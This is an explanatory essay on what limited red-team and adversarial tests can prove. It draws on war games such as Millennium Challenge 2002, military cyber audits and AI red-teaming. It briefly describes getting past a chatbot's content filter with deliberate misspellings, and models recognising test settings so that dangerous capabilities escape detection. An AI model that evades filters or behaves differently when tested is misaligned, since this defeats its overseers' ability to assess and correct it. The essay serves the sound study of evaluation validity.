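# What constrained adversarial tests can and cannot show about a system's safety

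## What is a constrained adversarial test, and what claims can it be used to support?

In an adversarial test, people or programs try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The system can be a naval convoy, an office network, a guarded building or an AI chatbot. Armed forces have practised the method longest. According to the UK Government's *Wargaming Handbook*, two Prussian officers wrote the rules of the first modern war game in the 1820s, and the Prussian army adopted it after a demonstration in 1824. Computer security later borrowed much of the military vocabulary, and AI developers now borrow techniques from computer security, as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes.

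The attackers in these tests rarely have as much freedom as real ones. They might have two weeks instead of two years, be forbidden to break anything, or face guards who know they are coming. Sometimes they start with an advantage over real attackers, such as a map of the building or a working password. A constraint is any limit or advantage that attackers or defenders have in the test but would not have in reality. Sponsors, the organisations that order and pay for tests, often cite the results as proof that a system is secure or safe. Whether a result supports that claim depends on the test's constraints.

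### Teams, rules and three examples

The red team plays the attacker and is also called the opposition force in military exercises. The blue team defends the system or, in an exercise that tests a new way of fighting, fights that way. A control group runs the exercise, sets its rules and decides disputed outcomes (the "white cell" in military usage, the "white team" in computer security). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines all three in its glossary. NIST's *White Team* entry also requires the referees to ensure that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work, which is already a constraint. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the red team's aim as improving security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and which defences work, and does not include certifying a system as secure.

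Two documents should exist before testing starts. The threat model describes who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. The rules of engagement are written rules for what the testers may and may not do; NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a security test starts. Many constraints arise because the rules of engagement forbid something that the attacker in the threat model would do.

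The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, a Royal Navy group that worked from 1942 to 1945, ran military exercises in which players acted as escort commanders defending a convoy against German submarines. The rules hid the submarines' tracks from the players, and a screen limited their view to what a commander would know in battle. The unit used its first games to study how a submarine would best approach a convoy at night. The results suggested, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover. The screen was not a constraint in the sense above, because real commanders saw no more than the players did.

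The usual constrained adversarial test of a computer network is the penetration test, in which testers mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes a typical case. Testers who play an outsider receive little more than a range of network addresses. They collect public information, scan for machines reachable from the internet, break into one, and use it to reach others behind the firewall. Testers who play a malicious insider start behind the firewall with an ordinary employee's account and try to expand its privileges.

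AI red-teaming applies the same idea to an AI model or a product built on one. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes a hypothetical social media platform that wants to add a chatbot which children are likely to use. The red team studies past incidents, asks civil society groups how children come across pornography, and writes prompts based on what it learns. It may find that deliberate misspellings get past the content filter, and the platform can then extend its list of prohibited prompts. The filter is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The misspelt prompt is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A team can use a static attack set, which it fixes before examining the defence, or adaptive attacks, which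 it designs or adjusts in response to that defence. It often reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that count as successful under a stated rule.

### Why every test has constraints

Nobody can lawfully or sensibly run a fully realistic attack on a system that people depend on. A large US military exercise in 2002 banned live ammunition and used electronic sensors on people, vehicles and buildings to tally the damage, according to Slate's *How Do the Pentagon's "War Games" Work?*. Networks keep serving their users during a test, and NIST warns that penetration testing can damage systems or put them out of action, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but never remove. Possessing, showing, distributing or making child sexual abuse material is an offence in the UK, and Ofcom points out that a company would therefore risk prosecution if it tried to make its image model produce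 some. Skilled attackers are also expensive to hire.

Limits on time and money are the most familiar constraints. NIST observes that tests often have a narrow scope because testers lack resources, especially time, whereas malicious attackers "can take whatever time they need". Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical AI testing exercise on eating-disorder content, with 10,000 prompts, would take 143 person-days. OpenAI invited 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before release, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on it. One practitioner told Ofcom that evaluators struggle to match determined users, who may spend hours persuading a model over many turns.

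Testers can have less access and knowledge than a real attacker, or more. A tester who knows only a range of network addresses has less than a criminal who has bribed an employee, while a tester with an administrator's account has more than most criminals. NIST advises teams that will test from both outside and inside to start outside. Otherwise they would bring inside knowledge to the outside test, which NIST says would reduce its validity. Outside groups that want to test AI models often have too little access, because some developers prohibit such testing and suspend the accounts of people who try it.

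A sponsor may also restrict methods. Organisations ban some tools, allow others only at certain times, and tell testers to stop when the next step would do damage. Testers sometimes infer the result of a forbidden attack instead of carrying it out. Thorn, a child-safety technology company, suggests checking separately whether an image model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, the testers conclude that it could combine them. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on an untested assumption about the model.

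Tests also differ in what the defenders know. The organisation's IT staff know about an overt test and consent to it, while only senior management knows about a covert one. Overt tests are cheaper, safer and more common, but NIST holds that covert tests give a better picture of everyday security, because administrators who do not expect an attack are no more alert than usual. AI testing has its own version of this problem, because part of the defence is the model's own behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. By July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, listed such awareness among behaviours that had become a major challenge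 to safety testing in practice.

The remaining kind of constraint is on the outcome. In free play, both sides choose their own actions and either can win. In a scripted test, the control group fixes some actions or outcomes in advance or imposes them during the exercise, as when the referees of Millennium Challenge 2002 restored a fleet that the red team had sunk. Scripting can be legitimate. For example, a commander who wants to rehearse a landing needs the landing to take place whatever the opposition does.

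### Four claims that a sponsor may draw

Engineers who write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some property, distinguish between evidence, arguments and claims. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement that people can judge true or false, and an argument as the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A test result is valid to the degree that it supports the claim someone draws from it, so the same result can be valid for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

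The most modest claim is that a flaw exists, and one success is enough to support it. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month war game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before the army could make a difference. Although no real ships moved, the game exposed a real shortage of transports, and British planners reworked their mobilisation and cross-Channel plans. A single game cannot show how often such a failure would occur. The UK Government handbook cautions that war games can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable.

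A sponsor whose system survives has a null result, meaning that the attackers did not achieve the failure they sought. This directly supports the claim that this attacker failed under these conditions. The claim needs little more than an accurate record, as long as it includes the conditions. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives a reason for including them. A prediction that someone will break into a system can never be refuted unless it specifies a time period, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet. Anyone can check a claim against the record if it names the attacker, the means and an end date.

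Buyers and regulators often want to know whether one system is safer than another. Red teams are useful because they can adapt their attacks to each target, but this also makes their results hard to compare. Ofcom concludes that evaluators may be able to gauge the risks of one model without being able to rank it against another. Benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which makes ranking easier but gives up the adaptation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which evaluators must first define using a probabilistic threat model, one that includes how likely the various attacks are. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks succeed against system A and 10 per cent against system B. If A's testers had a day and B's had a month, or if only one team counted partial answers as successes, the two figures estimate different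 things and are little evidence that A is safer.

The claim sponsors most often want, that the system is safe against real attackers, goes beyond the test record because it covers attacks that nobody tried. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that flaws frequently escape detection when red teams have little access or few resources.

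### The attacks that testers can try and the attacks that happen

To state the gap exactly, let T be the set of attacks available to the testers and R the set available to real attackers. Let F be the set of attacks that would succeed against the system, and S the subset of T that the testers tried.

A successful test finds at least one attack in both S and F. That attack matters in practice if it is also in R. To check this, someone has to judge whether a real attacker could carry out that one attack.

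A null result establishes only that S and F have no member in common. To conclude that the system is safe, meaning that R and F have no member in common, testers need two further premises. First, they must have searched T thoroughly enough that the failure of the attacks in S is good evidence about the rest of T. Second, T must cover R, so that the testers could have used any attack available to real attackers. Both premises concern attacks that nobody carried out, which is why there is an asymmetry between success and failure. Testers can partly check the thoroughness of their search with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a system known to have the flaw. If they miss the flaw there, a null result on another system is weak evidence that it lacks the flaw.

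A homeowner hires three locksmiths to test a door for an afternoon. They may pick the lock, but they may not kick or drill the door, try the windows, or talk a tenant into letting them in. If they pick the lock in twenty minutes, the owner has learned that the door is vulnerable, because burglars can pick locks too. The ban on other methods doesn't weaken that finding. If the locksmiths fail, the owner knows only that the lock held out against three people with picks for one afternoon. The hinges may still be rotten enough for a kick to break them. Every attack allowed in the test (T) is also among those available to burglars (R), so burglars could use any weakness the locksmiths find, but a large part of R remains untested.

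Suppose the owner gives the locksmiths the manufacturer's drawing of the lock and a copy to practise on. If they get in, the finding needs a second look, since it may depend on a drawing that no burglar could obtain. If they fail, the result is stronger than before, because burglars who pick the lock without the drawing would be unlikely to do better. Help enlarges T or makes the search of it more thorough, so it raises the value of a clean result and lowers that of a success. It does this only for the attacks it is relevant to, so a drawing of the lock does not help in judging the hinges.

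Most real tests mix the two. The locksmiths who may not kick the door also work in daylight, with permission, and without fear that a neighbour will call the police. These advantages are easy to overlook because nobody wrote them down as such. When T and R overlap but neither contains the other, someone must check whether each finding is realistic, and every clean result has gaps.

The five kinds of constraint affect different parts of this scheme. A shortage of time mainly shrinks S, but it also removes from T any attack that takes months. A ban on methods shrinks T, and a change in access can shrink or enlarge it. The defenders' foreknowledge alters F, because alert defenders stop attacks that would normally succeed. As with a handicap on the attackers, a break-in during an announced test is therefore stronger evidence that the system is unsafe, and a clean result is weaker evidence that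 it is safe. If the control group has fixed the winner in advance, the official result no longer depends on F, so a victory for the defenders is evidence only of what the control group decided.

Even a successful test leaves most of F unknown. NIST notes that covert testers usually get in through the most rudimentary weaknesses, and that such a test does not try to identify every vulnerability. An owner who repairs the three flaws in the report therefore can't assume there were no others. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the main objective of AI red-teaming as coverage, a comprehensive view of all the harms a system could do. In the notation above, coverage is an attempt to make T as wide as R, which is difficult because nobody has a list of R. Admiral Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in 1950 that players at the Naval War College had gone through the war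 with Japan in so many different ways that nothing in it surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks. Years of free and inventive play had still missed a method that the enemy later used.

Herley argues that this difficulty is general. Anyone can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation shows that it is secure, because security concerns what will not happen in future. A sponsor may try to avoid this problem by testing the system against a list of goals instead. That helps, because people can observe whether a system meets a goal, but an attacker who does something the model behind the list leaves out can do the harm while the system meets every goal. Mathematical proofs of security have the same problem, because they rely on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

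Clean results can still be strong evidence, even though the argument rules out any observation that settles the matter for good. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account, with each counterexample forcing a revision of the claim. Until a counterexample is found, how much a null result should raise confidence can partly be calculated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives an upper limit on that increase for a given testing budget.

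## What happened when an exercise's outcome was fixed in advance?

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an exercise that either side could win at first, but the control group ended up deciding the outcome. US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together, spent two years and $250 million on it. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, 13,500 service members took part at nine sites with live troops and 17 with computer simulations. Afterwards, the command declared its new concepts a success. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who led the red team, objected that the command had scripted the blue team's victory. The command admitted this in its final report, which the public could not read for years.

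In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructed the events from that report and from interviews with most of the senior officers involved. On 12 August 2002 Van Riper wrote the command a secret 21-page memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), in which he listed the constraints one by one and graded how much each would distort the command's conclusions. The memo became public only recently. The journalist Nate Jones requested it in 2013 and received a partly blacked-out copy eleven years later, as he describes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

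### What the command wanted to find out

The scenario was set in the Middle East in 2007. A rogue commander held more than half of a country with a weak government. He had chemical and biological weapons and was allied with several terrorist groups. The blue team, 350 people under Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate the weapons and end the regime's regional ambitions. Van Riper's red team of 90 had to keep the regime in power and reduce the US presence in the region.

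The command hoped that US forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations", campaigns that end a war quickly by attacking an enemy's will and ability to resist instead of wearing down its army. Several concepts supported this approach. Operational net assessment was a shared body of intelligence that treated the enemy as a web of political, military and economic links, so that planners could predict the effects of attacking one of them. In effects-based operations, commanders choose each action, such as an air raid or pressure on a financier, for its effect on the enemy's behaviour. A standing joint force headquarters, a permanent staff of about 55 specialists, would already know the region when a crisis began.

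*Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), a military journal article by an analyst at the command, set out the central hypothesis that a headquarters with these tools would let the 2007 force conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy". The exercise therefore had to supply a determined enemy to test the hypothesis.

The planning documents, six of which Van Riper quoted in his memo, were less clear about the purpose. The exercise directive said that the events would "demonstrate and assess" the concept. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it. An organiser who wants to demonstrate a concept or train people in it needs the event to go ahead and may reasonably arrange for it to go well, but validating the concept requires giving it a real chance to fail. Millennium Challenge had both purposes,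 and most of the later argument comes from treating a result that served one purpose as if it served the other.

### Unified Vision 2001 and the promise of free play

Van Riper had seen this happen before, in May 2001, when he played the enemy in Unified Vision, an earlier exercise on the same concepts. According to Zenko, the control group told him at a crucial point that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The control group assumed that future sensors would find them. The organisers had therefore imposed this result, so it could not count as evidence for the concepts. The command nevertheless told Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations.

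Officials at the command also praised Unified Vision for its foresight. *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002) reports that Dave Ozolek, an assistant director there, said Nostradamus could not have come closer to predicting the first battle of the next war. Ozolek may have been right about the scenario, but a realistic scenario does not make the results more credible if the control group supplies them.

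When Van Riper complained about the report to Congress, the command promised him that the next exercise would be free and honest. General William Kernan, who headed the command, repeated the promise to reporters on 18 July 2002, saying, "The OPFOR [opposition force] has the ability to win here." *Recommended reading* (2008) excerpts the *Army Times* article in which Sean Naylor reported the remark.

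### The strike on the fleet

The blue team opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming whatever he did. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, and two attempts to open talks had failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, keeping them over land, and saw no reaction. When the ultimatum expired the next day and a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait, he decided to strike first.

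Van Riper knew that the blue team could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. Missiles came from ground launchers, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives attacked. The salvo overwhelmed the fleet's missile defences and, in Zenko's account, sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, in five or ten minutes. Van Riper wrote in the memo that small boats, fishing vessels and similar assets "had minimal effects", although popular retellings often dwell on the speedboats.

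The command later argued that the result was partly an artefact of the exercise. Kernan explained why at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real amphibious ships were taking part off the US coast, where commercial traffic confined them to fixed lanes. The simulation moved the virtual fleet to match them, which put it within sight of the enemy shore, although the navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The software for the ships' self-defence systems also could not cope with crowded waters and began attacking commercial traffic, so the operators switched that part off.

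These objections are serious because they mean that the fleet was easier to sink than a real one. Van Riper's memo contains evidence that partly answers them. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare had judged the damage to each ship. When the modellers discovered that some of the fleet's defensive missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and judged the damage again. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses. But his correction did not address the fleet's position near the shore, so it remains uncertain how many ships a similar attack would sink in reality.

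The blue team's failure to see the attack coming is better established. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments and could watch both sides, told reporters at the September briefing that operational net assessment was supposed to let the blue team see and know everything and that "obviously, it failed". Cash knew that the red team was preparing to strike, and Bell had an inkling of it from talking to other commanders, but Bell's staff had no idea. Warning signs had been available, including an intelligence summary of 15 July, quoted by Van Riper, that described red aircraft training to hit a valuable US ship with missiles from several directions at once. The failure happened before anyone fired, so the faults in the model of the ships' defences cannot explain it.

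### Refloated ships and new orders

The strike endangered the rest of the programme. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg, marines off San Diego and troops at a desert training centre in California were waiting to carry out a real landing as part of the exercise. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. He ordered the control group to refloat the ships.

The control group then ruled that the red team had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the blue team needed to continue. He added that the official results differed from the simulation's in similar ways throughout the rest of the exercise, including for air and land forces. Zenko describes the fleet being refloated once, but *Six Rules for Wargaming*, a War on the Rocks article by red team member Gary Anderson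 and Dave Dilegge, describes several refloatings, with the red team losing more of its capabilities each time.

As the landing approached, the control group's orders became more specific. It forbade the red team to shoot at the blue team's transport aircraft, including the V-22, a new aircraft whose large propellers made it easy to see on radar. It also told the red team to place its air defences in the open. Van Riper's memo reproduces some of the messages sent to the simulation operators on 29 July. The operators were to switch on the radars of the surviving air defence launchers, so that the blue team could find and destroy them, and to leave the launchers exposed for 13 hours. If that did not work, they were to turn the launchers off in the two hours before the landing. Another message described adjusting troop numbers at the objectives "in order to set force ratios".

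By then Van Riper was no longer effectively in command. His chief of staff in the exercise, the retired army colonel George Utter, was also a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command, and Utter's real superior was the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith. On the morning of 29 July, Van Riper found Utter giving the staff different instructions from his own. He told the *Army Times* that he gave up command so that Utter would not have to choose between the two. He stayed on as an adviser, which may be why Joint Forces Command's spokesman, Captain John Carman, could say there was "no record" of his quitting, as *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002) reports.

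The blue team then destroyed the red air and naval forces, secured the shipping lanes, and seized or neutralised the chemical and biological weapons.

### Van Riper's grades

In the memo, Van Riper graded each constraint by how much it would affect the command's ability to assess its concepts, not by how much it had hurt his chances of winning. This is the right criterion for anyone who wants to use the results. The table gives eight of the constraints, the reasons he recorded for them, and his grades.

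| Constraint | Recorded reason | Effect on assessing the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No major red attacks at night (21:00 to 09:00) except in response to the blue team | Too few blue support staff and simulation operators for round-the-clock play | Significant |
| Ballistic missile launches only in set daily windows, with advance notice | Ties between the simulation and real-world systems | Significant |
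| No interference with the blue deployment in the 17 days before the start | The blue team could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| No concealment, in the first two days, of how the red commander and his government were related | Too few staff from US civilian agencies, who also had real duties | Significant |
| Exercise director's control of red forces from 29 July, bypassing the red commander | The blue team had not created the conditions for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events | Very significant |
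| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the red commander; later, the blue response would need a higher security classification | Significant |
| Scripted surrender on two of four disputed islands, 5 August | The blue team could not assemble enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone; very significant together with the other scripting |
| Scripted location for the red commander, from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August | The blue team could not find him in the simulation | Very significant |

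Van Riper was an interested party, and he called these judgements subjective. He had disliked the concepts before the exercise began, and during it he saw none of the blue team's information. But he rated the one-sided simulated news coverage as a minor problem. He also thought that three changes to the night-time rules in three days had a minimal effect, although one version let the blue team start fights on land and forbade the red team to do so. The most damaging entries depend least on his opinion, because in them he quoted the control group's own messages with their dates and times.

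In his entries, he also noted almost no diplomacy and very little propaganda from the blue team, although effects-based operations were meant to combine these with force. Members of the control group later told him that the blue team had produced plenty of propaganda but that it had never reached the red team. Either way, the red team could not react to blue propaganda, so the exercise could not show whether it would have worked on an enemy.

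The blue team also had an advantage in equipment. It had an airborne laser and other systems that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, while the red team had to document every capability it wanted to a high standard. The blue team fired 117 ship-launched interceptors at ballistic missiles. By Van Riper's count, the navy would have owned only 50 suitable ones, even if those had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of this missile defence.

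At the end of the memo, he wrote that the exercise "can only be presented as a training exercise" that had perhaps helped develop some procedures. He thought the result had been predetermined since 31 July at the latest.

### The command's changing verdict

In August, Carman, speaking for the command, said the exercise had validated all the major concepts, according to *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006). Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, said he wanted to rid people of the idea that "somehow the books were cooked". The Taipei Times (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also denied that the exercise was rigged.

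By the September briefing Kernan was claiming less. Only two of the four primary concepts, the standing headquarters and a group that linked the military with civilian agencies, were going forward as "sort of certified". Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. These two concepts depended on understanding and influencing an enemy, whereas the two that went forward were ways of organising Americans. Myers wrote that the exercise had made "significant progress in validating several new concepts", but concluded that the existing force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired.

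The command released its 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* in 2012. The summary describes the exercise as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and Jones found that the report rates the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Zenko, however, quotes a passage that supports Van Riper's central claim. In it, the command acknowledged that it had restricted the red team until "the end state was scripted", and that this had ensured a blue victory.

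### The case for the command

Kernan's main defence was that he was short of time. He had the C-17 transport aircraft for the landing for only 36 hours, and about 17 days for the whole exercise, because the services needed their forces elsewhere and some were already supporting the war in Afghanistan. Congress had told him to combine live troops with simulation. The red team asked to contaminate the landing area with long-lasting chemicals. A real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither, so he refused. He also said he regretted using the words "free play".

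This is a good reason for barring chemical weapons on the day of the landing. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the decision, because officials also gave several other reasons. On 29 July the exercise director told Van Riper that such an attack did not fit the character he was playing, and Cash repeated this in September. Van Riper replied that the command's own experts on the adversary had created a character who would use chemical weapons if anyone invaded his mainland. When the red team asked again on 1 August, the control group cited the security classification.

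Mayer argued that any event of this size needs some scripting, since otherwise nobody could bring its parts together. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes Pace's defence of the refloating, in which he asked whether a player who dies on the first day should sit idle for the next 13 or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. Pace was right about the refloating, because organisers can record a defeat, reset the pieces and continue, and the second run can be as informative as the first. But his argument does not apply to the orders of 29 July, which removed the possibility that the revived player could lose.

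Kernan also said that Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, in which units practise against known standards, whereas the command was running an experiment to test a hypothesis. This distinction works against Kernan, because troops can still learn from practising in an exercise with a fixed outcome, but fixing the outcome of an experiment defeats its purpose of testing a hypothesis about defeating an enemy. At the same briefing, Cash said that he wanted his concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail, which is the proper attitude for an experiment.

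Kernan's position is stronger when he describes what he was measuring. At one point the control group forced the blue commander into a risky raid, on a timetable the scenario would not have produced. Kernan said he wanted to see whether the headquarters could gather intelligence, decide and pass orders down the chain quickly enough, and was less interested in whether the raid succeeded. Organisers may legitimately impose a situation for that purpose, provided they report how fast the staff worked and do not count the raid as a victory.

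Zenko thinks the familiar version of the story is misleading because it mostly comes from Van Riper. In his view, the demands of Congress, confusion about the objectives and unclear lines of authority made the shortcomings inevitable. Van Riper had come to win outright and expose the concepts' flaws, and he distrusted the command from the start. Zenko also found that some participants learned a great deal. One was Bell, who said that the red team had "sunk my damn navy". He became a leading advocate of red teams and later directed the creation of at least 20. Kernan said before the exercise that he expected some of the things being tested to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, which suggests that he was not planning a fraud.

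All of this is relevant to whether the officers acted reasonably, and many of them probably did, but it does not change what the result can show. A shortage of aircraft explains why the red team could not defend against the landing, but the exercise still did not test the landing against a real defence.

### Which conclusions survive the scripting

The blue team's final victory is not evidence that the concepts worked. It would be evidence only if victory was more likely with good concepts than with bad ones, and once the control group had guaranteed it, it was certain either way. Someone who thought beforehand that the concepts had a 50 per cent chance of working should not change that estimate because of the victory. Testing the hypothesis that Myers described required a determined enemy, and from 29 July the blue team did not face one.

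Scripting can also make smaller results unreliable, even when they seem independent of the outcome. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a plan for a special forces raid on a terrorist group as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper said that the information behind the plan came directly from a special operations cell inside the control group, and that staff later worked backwards to connect it to the database. In September, Cash told reporters about what may have been the same plan. He also credited net assessment, saying it had persuaded the commander to go after individuals instead of using a large conventional force.

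The findings about procedures and equipment are more reliable, because most of them did not depend on the red team. In June the army sent the blue team's intended headquarters to Afghanistan, leaving the command less than two weeks to prepare another. Kernan said the standing headquarters' specialists helped the replacement staff do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. During the exercise Bell planned the landings aboard a C-17 while in contact with more than 400 commanders and planners, using a system that had cost about $500,000. These observations show that the staff could organise itself quickly and that the equipment worked, but not that the communications would survive an enemy's attempts to disrupt them.

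The early finding that the fleet was vulnerable also still holds, with the reservations about the fleet's position and defences, because it came from the part of the exercise in which the red team had the most freedom. The best-supported finding is that the new intelligence process did not warn the staff about a large attack, since Cash confirmed this himself.

The command's scripting also unintentionally left some evidence of where the concepts may have been failing, because the control group usually stepped in when events were going against the blue team. When the blue team could not find the red commander, the control group supplied his location. When the blue team could not gather enough force to take four islands, the control group had two of them surrender. But this evidence was ambiguous. Van Riper wrote that the need to script the surrender could mean that the designers had made the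 red forces too strong, that net assessment had failed to direct the blue attacks, or that the simulation had left the red team with more troops than it should have had.

Even a completely free exercise would not have justified the word "validated". Anderson and Dilegge argue in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that war games can identify problems, and a series of them can discredit a bad concept, but a single game cannot validate anything. They point out that the German army kept war-gaming what became known as blitzkrieg even after it had worked in Poland, and overhauled its plans for invading France as a result.

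## What do limits on time, targets and methods hide?

A test with an open outcome can still miss most of what an attacker could do if the testers have too little time or are barred from some targets and methods. US military cyber testing is a well-documented example. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sponsors red teams in military exercises and describes in its annual reports what they could and could not do.

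### Breaking in with simple tools

The auditors read test reports on selected weapon systems that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017, generally late in development. They also interviewed the military's test organisations and officials from nine major programmes. They found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger a mission. To keep the audit unclassified, they named no system and left some details vague, so outsiders cannot check individual cases.

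The testers rarely needed advanced techniques. A team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Other teams could look up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults when installing the software. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time, and another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Scanning, which is among the first things most attackers would do, was enough to partly shut down some systems.

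Defenders often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. In one system, the intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

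One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system and would not care whether a password took hours or days. The official is right that the nine seconds should not be used to rank systems, but the password is still evidence of a flaw, whether guessing it takes seconds or days.

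Many programme officials still believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, although testers routinely defeated badly implemented controls. Others dismissed poor results as unrealistic, partly because the testers had received inside information.

### Why the number of flaws found is a minimum

Most of these tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Outside events cut one short, leaving the team only 41 hours with the system. For comparison, GAO describes a 2014 attack in which intruders spent at least 14 months in the networks of the US government's Office of Personnel Management.

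The number of flaws in a test report is a minimum, because testers who are short of time look for the easiest or most effective way in. Suppose a system has 30 exploitable flaws and a team needs three of them to take control. The team finds a default password, uses it to read an administrator's unencrypted credentials, and takes over the system through a missing software update. It then has no reason to look for a second route. Its report lists three flaws. Even if the developers repair all three, 27 remain, and nobody knows how many there are.

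A second test does not necessarily find more than the first. The developers of one system had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the next team took control by using the same vulnerabilities. Officials blamed a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. Testers who can get in through a known flaw have little need to search for new ones, so repeated testing reveals more only if someone fixes the known flaws between tests.

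Short tests seem to miss flaws that longer ones would find. DOT&E's *FY17 Cybersecurity*, its review of the fiscal year that ended in September 2017, reported that teams with more time to plan and carry out attacks often found more vulnerabilities and better understood what those vulnerabilities meant for military operations. This was not a controlled comparison, so the teams with more time may also have been more skilled or faced weaker networks. The finding also does not show how many more flaws another month of testing would uncover.

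### Targets and attacks that nobody tried

Some targets were off limits no matter how much time the testers had. Officials said they could not fully assess one weapon system's security because it relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the testers had no permission to attack. Security concerns kept another team from attacking through classified networks. Several tests restricted or simulated the weapon's connections to other systems. A simulated connection can reveal flaws in the weapon's own software, but the simulated system at the other end has only the weaknesses its designers thought to include.

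The tests also omitted some kinds of attack. They generally simulated attackers of low to moderate ability and left out industrial control systems, which can run a ship's engines and fire suppression. They also excluded counterfeit parts, which an enemy might use to compromise a weapon before it is assembled. GAO accepted that there were practical reasons for these limits, but concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities.

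The ban on contractor networks left a serious gap because real attackers go through contractors. The intruders at the personnel agency logged in with a contractor's credentials, and DOT&E noted numerous reports in fiscal 2017 of attackers stealing unclassified data from defence contractors. A similar gap opened when the military began moving secret data to commercial clouds. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021 warned that contracts with cloud companies did not let the Pentagon independently test the companies' infrastructure. By fiscal 2023, a major set of cloud contracts and recent legislation required realistic tests, but DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year reported that limited access had still prevented independent assessment.

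Leaving a method of attack out of testing can hide serious weaknesses. For example, an attacker can hide malicious code in radio signals and reach an aircraft or ship through its receivers, without touching an ordinary computer network. The Pentagon's cyber defences concentrated on ordinary networks. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 reports that when testers tried radio attacks, they found that relatively simple ones could cause major disruption to missions. Spending more time testing the ordinary networks would not have revealed this.

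### Break-ins without consequences

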